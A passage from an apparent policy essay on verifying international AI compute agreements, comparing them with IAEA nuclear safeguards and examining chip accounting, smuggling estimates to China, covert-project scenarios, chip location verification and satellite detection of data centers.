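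Wider declarations give a cheating state more information to keep consistent. If it makes centrifuge parts, it has to declare the factory and explain where the parts went, or hide the factory too. The Additional Protocol can also prompt governments to correct earlier omissions. In 2004, as South Korea prepared its first declaration under the protocol, the government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. A similar compute agreement would require states to declare chip purchases, orders for cooling equipment and large new electricity connections, as well as the data centers themselves.

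Environmental sampling works because handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles, which settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. They can often tell natural uranium from enriched uranium, and therefore whether the site's declared work explains the particles.

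Iran is the best example. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations there, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, as the IAEA told its board in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, and some of the work had used undeclared material. Iran had tried to clean the sites up, but the particles were still there more than fifteen years later. Inspectors did need to know where to take samples, however. Israel's prime minister had publicly named the Turquzabad site in 2018, after Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive.

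The IAEA also buys satellite images. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 visits in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial images. That is about 15 images per state, plenty for watching places of interest but far too few for searching whole countries. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips about suspected sites, and the IAEA combines them with its own more limited information.

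### What the "broader conclusion" rests on

When the IAEA finds that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it calls this finding the broader conclusion. The agency reconsiders it every year, and only states with the protocol in force can receive it. In 2024, 31 states had the standard agreement but no protocol, so the IAEA could draw a conclusion only about their declared material. According to a 2026 EU statement, 75 states had the broader conclusion, the same number as in 2024, and evaluations were still under way for 63 others.

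According to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes*, the United Arab Emirates' third consecutive broader conclusion was based on the details of nuclear sites, material and technology that the country had to report, further information it volunteered, inspections to verify all this, and other sources. Much of this evidence comes from the state itself, which is why the consistency checks that Hooper described matter so much.

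The conclusion therefore means that a serious search found nothing, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find anything that was there. A small state with one research reactor and an open press is fairly easy to assess, but assessing a large one with uranium mines, a centrifuge industry and military sites that inspectors rarely enter is much harder and could take many years.

Baker found no known major failure of the system that combines the standard agreement with the Additional Protocol. Even the weapons programs that inspectors missed under the older system came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. This is encouraging, but the record under the protocol includes at most a few known attempts at a serious violation, and it would omit any that succeeded. If there were three known attempts and inspectors caught them all, a system that catches only 37% of attempts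 would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching that record.

The states of most concern have also tended to avoid the protocol. Syria never brought it into force, and Iran applied it voluntarily for some years but stopped in 2021. The protocol's good record may therefore partly reflect which states accepted it.

### Who found Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Routine inspections discovered none of the three best-known secret nuclear sites of the 2000s.

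In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. It is still disputed whether the group discovered the site itself or learned of it from a foreign intelligence service. Outside analysts then used commercial satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it did not yet have to report the plant, because the rules it then followed required a state to provide the design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The agency has since pressed states to report new facilities as soon as they decide to build them. A compute agreement would need a similar rule, since a data center is easiest to notice and inspect while it is under construction.

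American, British and French intelligence agencies were already watching Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, when Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009. The three countries' leaders revealed the plant publicly four days later. Iran probably declared it because it had realized they knew about it.

In 2007, Israeli intelligence identified a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar, in the Syrian province of Deir el-Zour, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September. The United States gave the IAEA information about the reactor only in April 2008. By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors still found man-made uranium particles. Syria maintained for years that the destroyed structure had been an ordinary military building.

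The case ended only after a change of government. In August 2026, inspectors visited Deir el-Zour and a second location that the new Syrian authorities had pointed out, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that the agency found the former government had been building a reactor. Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that inspectors also found 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal at a newly declared site. The agency then considered all its outstanding questions resolved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

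The reactor had been publicly known since 2008, and a reactor needs fuel. Yet 73 tonnes of uranium metal stayed undeclared for almost nineteen years after the bombing, until a new government disclosed it.

In all three cases, exiles or foreign governments provided the first public disclosure or the decisive information, and inspectors then supplied the technical evidence. That evidence is important because other countries are far more likely to believe a laboratory result than a rival's accusation. But without outside tips, a verification body would probably have learned of these sites much later.

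### Access to Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month, and that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

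Some inspections resumed that autumn, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said its staff had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. They did not get into the bombed ones, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections were expected to go ahead after a preliminary agreement to end the war. The bombed sites were still closed in November, when Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. At the end of the month Iran again rejected demands for access, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

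The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 in September to report it to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and have vetoes. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. North Korea made a similar argument in March 1993, citing American and South Korean military exercises. Whatever either government's motives, a country may fear that a list of sites for inspectors will be used to choose targets, and data centers are hard to protect from bombs.

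Iran's partly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan shows that declaring a site is of little use unless inspectors know where it is and can visit it. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant just before the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Associated Press. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had also not let inspectors see the design.

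*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and that AI verification will face the same problem. The case of Iran supports this. Inspectors there have the instruments and the legal right to use them, and they have long been ready to return, but their old figures become less useful as they wait. A register of chips would lose value in the same way, because after eighteen months without access, inspectors would know only where the chips used to be.

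### How computing differs from nuclear material

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that can last for years. Inspectors in Iran found particles from work that had stopped more than fifteen years earlier, and waste from North Korea contradicted its account of plutonium reprocessing two years before. After an AI training run, the operator can copy the model file elsewhere, erase the drives and put the chips to ordinary use, leaving no residue for inspectors to sample. Some evidence may remain in electricity bills, network logs, purchase records and the memories of staff, but people can alter or withhold most of it.

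Delay is more dangerous in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. In North Korea, about seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal demand for access, and the waste was still worth sampling. A frontier training run takes about 100 days. If inspectors needed seven months to get into a suspected data center, the run could be over and the model in use somewhere else. Refusing access would then be an effective way to cheat, unless the agreement treated refusal as a serious violation.

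A secret data center also looks much like a legal one. Enriched uranium particles in a carpet warehouse are suspicious whatever the owner says, but rows of AI chips in a commercial building are suspicious only if inspectors know that the building should be on the register and isn't. Computing also has so many ordinary uses that inspectors would have to rule out far more innocent sites than nuclear inspectors do.

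A large cluster is conspicuous while it is running. Ten thousand H100s continuously draw about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat that the operator has to remove. In this respect a data center is more like Tarmiya, where Iraq used an electromagnetic enrichment method that needed enormous amounts of electricity, than like Fordow, a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges need only a small fraction as much electricity for the same enrichment, which made later plants easier to hide. Better algorithms and more efficient chips could weaken the power signal from AI training in the same way. Even at Tarmiya, inspectors recognized the importance of the electrical supply only once they were inside the site.

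## How much undeclared compute would matter, and how much could exist

A hidden data center matters only if it can do the work that the parties to an agreement wanted to prevent. Sixteen chips probably can't, but 100,000 can. The threshold depends partly on training time, since larger clusters finish training runs sooner, and partly on how much secret training the other parties could tolerate.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

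The computation that a cluster performs over a period is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. If an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 40%, it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, clusters of different sizes would take roughly this long:

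| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Sixteen H100s, the registration limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. Ten thousand H100s would take three days. Scher and colleagues estimated two years for the sixteen because they assumed a faster pace.

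A real project would take longer than the table suggests, because developers run many smaller experiments before a big run, and a secret developer would have to run those on the same chips.

There is little agreement about which column matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set compute limits, and the strictest bans training above 10^24 FLOP while the loosest allow it up to 10^27. Two of the proposals with the 10^27 limit also cap the speed of any single cluster, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20, which are the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the lower speed cap would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher cap would need ten months.

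The amount of undeclared compute that matters will shrink over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that now takes a month to train on 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 for the same month in two years and 1,200 in four. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering their threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out a data center at about 10,000 H100s, and the cluster needed to train this model would shrink to that size in just over two years.

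Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden clusters is the first part of verification to fail. Monitoring known sites gets more expensive when more sites matter, but inspectors can still do it.

### What counts as a significant violation

No inspectorate could promise to find every hidden chip, and arms control treaties don't usually demand that level of detection. The usual standard is that each party should be able to detect a violation before it becomes militarily significant, and in time to respond. A country that legally has a thousand missiles gains little from hiding five more. The IAEA's equivalent threshold is the "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

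Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, observe that writers on AI tend to confuse the IAEA's inspections with arms control treaties, under which the parties check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. A fixed quantity suits the IAEA, but two rivals care whether a hidden cluster would give one of them an important advantage, which depends on what the other has.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would probably fall further behind every year if everyone else were still training openly with millions of chips, but it could eventually overtake them all if they had stopped training large models. So an agreement to halt AI development needs much better detection than an agreement to slow it down.

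Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around worst cases. The more dangerous a technology is, they argue, the harder it is for governments to ignore the most extreme scenarios. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. AI has many such scenarios, including a rival secretly crossing some decisive threshold first. A government that insists on ruling out every conceivable hidden cluster will never sign an agreement, so no clusters will be inspected.

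This seems right as advice about whether to sign an agreement, but it is less helpful for deciding what to look for. Nobody knows how much compute would be the equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium, and for some AI risks even one successful violation might be too many. Pessimistic assumptions are also useful when designing verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately makes them about both the technology and the politics, and still finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in the tools.

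A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. The formula above can help them define a significant breach if they can estimate how quickly they would catch a violator. If they expect to find a hidden cluster within a year and to need three more months to stop it, the violator has 15 months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 6,300 H100s, so inspectors need methods that can find clusters of that size. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, they need methods that can find clusters of about 63 H100s.

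### Counting chips the way inspectors count plutonium

Analysts can estimate how much compute somebody could be hiding by counting the chips that exist and subtracting those whose owner and location are known. This method, called chip accounting, is modeled on the nuclear material balance. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors take the amount present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of the equipment.

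In a large plant, a small percentage error in measurement can hide a lot of plutonium. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could be missing without anyone being sure of it.

The same problem arises with chips. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by one recent count, so a 1% error would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents by accounting alone, inspectors would have to know the world total to within 0.05%. If the stock grows tenfold, they will have to know it to within 0.005%.

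Unlike plutonium, chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so in principle inspectors could count them exactly. In practice, errors would come from paperwork: servers that changed hands twice, faulty boards that were returned to the factory or thrown away, and buyers that turn out to be shell companies. Most chips missing from the records would not be in a secret data center, but inspectors couldn't tell which ones were.

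### Known owners and unknown locations

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI puts the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

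The 20.2 million units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the world's compute, which implies a similar total of about 22 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different.

A chip's owner can be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI also catalogs large data centers, using permits, company documents and satellite images, but the cataloged sites housed only about 15% of the 20.2 million. That leaves at least 12.7 million with a known owner but no cataloged location. The catalog has kept growing, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* showed 96 sites on November 18, 2026, with 76 operating and 20 under construction. But the catalog covers only the largest sites, and a few researchers compile it from public sources. Inspectors with a right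 to see company records would surely locate far more.

Inspectors might still run into cases like Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 until late 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 have a known owner and supplier, but their location is unknown. There could be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none of them went to China.

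The owner of the compute may also have little to do with the work done on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A register of owners would therefore show almost no compute for these two leading AI developers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is reasonable for a smuggler or a rogue company but much weaker for a government, which could also use chips whose owners are known. It could pressure a domestic cloud company to move some of its registered chips without reporting the move.

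Outsiders know particularly little about China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the country's chips from public evidence and produces such a wide range that it urges the US government to get better information from cloud companies, for instance by making them identify their customers.

### What chip smuggling shows

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. This smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of how many chips can be diverted from the official supply chain while a government is trying to stop it.

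Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates of the total, one from chips leaving legitimate channels and the other from chips on sale inside China.

The first estimate starts from indictments and investigative journalism. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on what is known about tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a rough check, if half the alleged chips reached China and made up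 a quarter of the true total, smugglers moved about 560,000 H100-equivalents. The full model gives a median of 530,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. At 10% the same calculation gives 1.4 million, and at 80% it gives about 180,000. The estimate also depends on two cases that make up nearly nine-tenths of the listed total. One is the Megaspeed discrepancy, and the other is an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The estimate would drop sharply if either case turned out to be mostly a misunderstanding, and rise sharply if investigators found another on that scale.

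For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate, and Epoch uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these vendors. This gives a median of 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

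Epoch AI then averages simulated values from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. It acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined range starts at 290,000, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. The narrowing would be justified if the estimates were independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty is likely wider than the combined range.

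The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. CNAS also cited indirect evidence. Only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so demand for American chips was strong. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

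An analyst at ChinaTalk made a third estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its gray-market calculation.

Smuggling evidently didn't end in 2025. Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips that were likely still reaching China, some through university purchases and others through Southeast Asian countries. The report, *Covert Compute*, written for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, trade data and company filings.

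These smuggling figures don't measure how many chips are in secret data centers, because selling the chips is legal inside China and most buyers are presumably ordinary companies that run them in ordinary buildings. If China joined an agreement, its government could find and register many of them. Orders were also often for only a few hundred chips, and a violator would have to bring together thousands. The smuggling does show that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents can disappear from the manufacturer's and the exporting country's records within about two years. A government could omit some of them from its declaration knowing that foreign sales records wouldn't reveal the omission. One-sixtieth of the median estimate would be enough for a cluster of 11,000 H100-equivalents.

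### Plan A and its covert project

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the most detailed attempt to work out what a hidden cluster could achieve. It recommends a deal called Plan A and illustrates it with a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. AI then progresses slowly and openly until 2040.

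*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. In the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has around 200 million.

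Alexander applies the 98.5% both to the world's chips and to China's alone. If 1.5% of the world's 200 million chips stay hidden, that is 3 million, six times the size of the covert project. The project's 500,000 chips are 1.5% of 33 million, so the figures agree if the 98.5% refers to China's chips and China has about a sixth of the world's compute in 2029. China's share at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was probably somewhat less than a tenth. A sixth is possible, given how fast Chinese companies are trying to expand production, but it is an inference from the published numbers. If China's share stayed at a tenth, 500,000 would be 2.5% of its chips.

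Under most proposed agreements, 500,000 H100-equivalents would be an enormous violation. At 40% utilization they would pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10^26 in six days. The group claims that the project would still progress slowly, and Alexander reports an estimate that it would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team explained why. Even if the government had prepared skillfully for the diversion, the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also have to stay hidden, and it would struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research because somebody would be monitoring their use. The team's best guess was a 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected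 before 2040. They thought it much more likely, around 50%, that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

In the version of the scenario where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only about a year after the deal's restrictions would be fully in place. A covert project would still need more than ten years to get there, because that year of work assumes laboratories with thirty times its compute. If progress were simply proportional to compute, the project would need thirty years. It would need less because a good idea from someone else can save a great deal of computation, and Plan A makes all AI research public. The covert project could use that research without publishing its own. Plan A therefore has the legal developers improve their models mainly through bigger training runs, which the covert project can't copy, and slows down the search for better algorithms.

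Another commenter asked what would happen if the covert project found a radically different design, perhaps one closer to the brain. Someone replied that sudden breakthroughs using much less than frontier compute had been rare. That is a fair point, but history is limited evidence here because few well-funded state projects have had a decade, half a million chips and no other way to win.

Chip wear would make a long covert project harder. Some people expect most chips to fail after about five years of heavy use. If they do, a project that needs more than a decade would have to replace its entire stock at least once and get every replacement past the controls on new chips.

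The 98.5% figure looks like the weakest part of the estimate. Customer records are a good way to find chips bought openly. But if Epoch AI is right that a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025 had been smuggled, those records would lead to the wrong place for a large share of the older stock. The records for Chinese-made chips are in China, so finding 98.5% would require the Chinese government's cooperation, yet the estimate is meant to describe what happens when that government cheats. Looking for visibly large data centers would make up some of the difference. The estimate could still turn out to be right, but with today's public evidence, only 78% of chips can be traced to an owner and 15% to a cataloged site.

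### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

The main argument for tracking advanced chips is that they come from a handful of companies, while buildings that could hold a small cluster are very common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, includes chip factory inspections, production tracking and a registry of chip locations among its measures.

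Besides checking the designers and factories, inspectors could count components at other stages of production that few companies control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the step that joins memory and processor into one package. Inspectors could check counts from separate companies against each other. If the memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plants reported 900,000, someone would have to explain the difference. Inspectors would then follow each chip through testing and shipping to a registered site. If they couldn't track production at a factory, the parties could halt production there.

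Lower thresholds also weaken tracking less than searching, because a chip leaves the factory the same way whether it ends up in a cluster of 100,000 or 100. Tracking does become somewhat less reliable, since stealing a few hundred chips in transit is easier than stealing many thousands. A secret factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build one that makes frontier chips, although it would become more feasible if much simpler chips were good enough.

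Once a chip has been installed, inspectors need to know that it stays there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early comparison of ways to check this remotely. The leading method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. With several servers, inspectors can narrow down where the chip could be.

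Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern processors can already prove their identity in this way and that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress, would require manufacturers to track their chips but let them choose how.

The method can show, for example, that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but it can't show which building it is in. It also works only while the chip responds. An owner who moves chips to a secret site will disconnect them, and the inspectors will learn that 5,000 chips stopped responding on a certain day. That warning is useful, and it gives the inspectors a last known address and a company to question, but it doesn't tell them where the chips went.

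The bigger limit is the stock of chips that companies sold before tracking began, which is why Scher and colleagues do not rely on tracking new chips alone. That stock grows every month without a tracking system, and inspectors have to find those chips through declarations, sales records and searches, which tracking was supposed to replace.

Better algorithms could more than make up for hidden chips wearing out. Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s and a fifth of the survivors fail every year. After four years it has about 4,100 left. If the compute needed for a given level of ability has meanwhile fallen threefold a year, those 4,100 can do what would have taken 330,000 at the start. This assumes that the hidden project gets all the new algorithms, which an effective ban on AI research would prevent. Without such a ban, a small gap in the first inventory becomes more dangerous over time,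 even if no more chips go missing.

Consumer hardware is another gap, because nobody would track every gaming card. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone unless production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then cap and trade consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them to be useless for training AI.

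## Detecting undeclared data centers: signals and their size limits

Chip accounting can show that hardware is missing, but not where it is. A data center takes up space, gives off heat, uses electricity, and needs permits, equipment and staff, any of which can reveal it. Most of these signals weaken quickly as a site gets smaller, and several are useful only if the host government cooperates.

### Satellite images

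Satellites can photograph a building without anyone's permission, and arms control treaties protect the practice. In the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", a state's own ways of watching another. Scher and colleagues borrowed this clause for their draft, and the 2010 New START treaty has similar language.

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a building, so analysts look for equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite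 Imagery*. But an ordinary cloud data center can have all three features, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish it from an AI data center.

Images work very well for checking a company's claims about a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs showed 35.

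In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because outside researchers have trouble getting recent images. Intelligence agencies can get them more easily. Aircraft take sharper pictures and can photograph a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them.

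### Why cooling equipment gives away a large site

Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their analysis of satellite detection on the heat a site must remove, which rises with its power use. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) but needs only about 2,000 square meters, roughly a quarter of a soccer field. To remove that much heat, operators normally install an array of cooling towers or a plant of large water-cooled chillers, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW.

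In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. That 3% is still more than 150,000 buildings, so a single tower beside a small building is weak evidence of a data center. Analysts can instead look for a tall array of towers on the ground, big enough to cool 10 MW, next to a building that seems far too small to need it.

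At 1 MW, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Manufacturers' standard designs at that size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts (kW), the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

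The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | What it resembles | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large tower arrays or chiller plants | Other large data centers, the biggest cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tower arrays or large chillers | Other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, some factories | Mostly, by satellite |
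| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioners | Many mid-size businesses | Not from its appearance |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They add that nobody has studied concealment enough to be precise. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that it also remains substantially uncertain about its estimates of covert projects, and that its members had different intuitions about them.

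A data center that inspectors detect may not be violating any rules. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some in China. The American government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of them drawing hundreds of megawatts. Inspectors could compare a list of that length with the register and visit the sites that weren't on it. But the same estimate puts the number of data centers above 100 kW at 10,000 to 30,000, not counting other businesses that look like them.

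### How good is the evidence for the 10 MW limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the size limit for satellite detection rests largely on one piece of work, a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every tested site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller sites in the sample, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

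Four missed sites are far too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A classifier that finds 53% of them would still miss four in a row about one time in twenty. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 MW, the size of the largest one missed, and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be 4 MW, enough to power about 4,000 H100s.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also limited evidence, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites Clymer tested. A classifier that misses 14% of large sites would still have a 5% chance of finding them all in a test of 20, as would one that misses 26% in a test of 10. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which anyone running the classifier over a whole country would need.

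A larger sample would fix these problems, but it would still contain only sites that somebody had already located. Most owners of known data centers have no reason to disguise them, so a classifier is likely to score best on those buildings and could score much lower on hidden ones.

### A public catalog of data centers

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for locating and measuring AI data centers. The search usually begins with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

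To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts its cooling units and the fans on each, measures the fans, and applies a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate, although the researchers had used some of those comparisons to tune the model.

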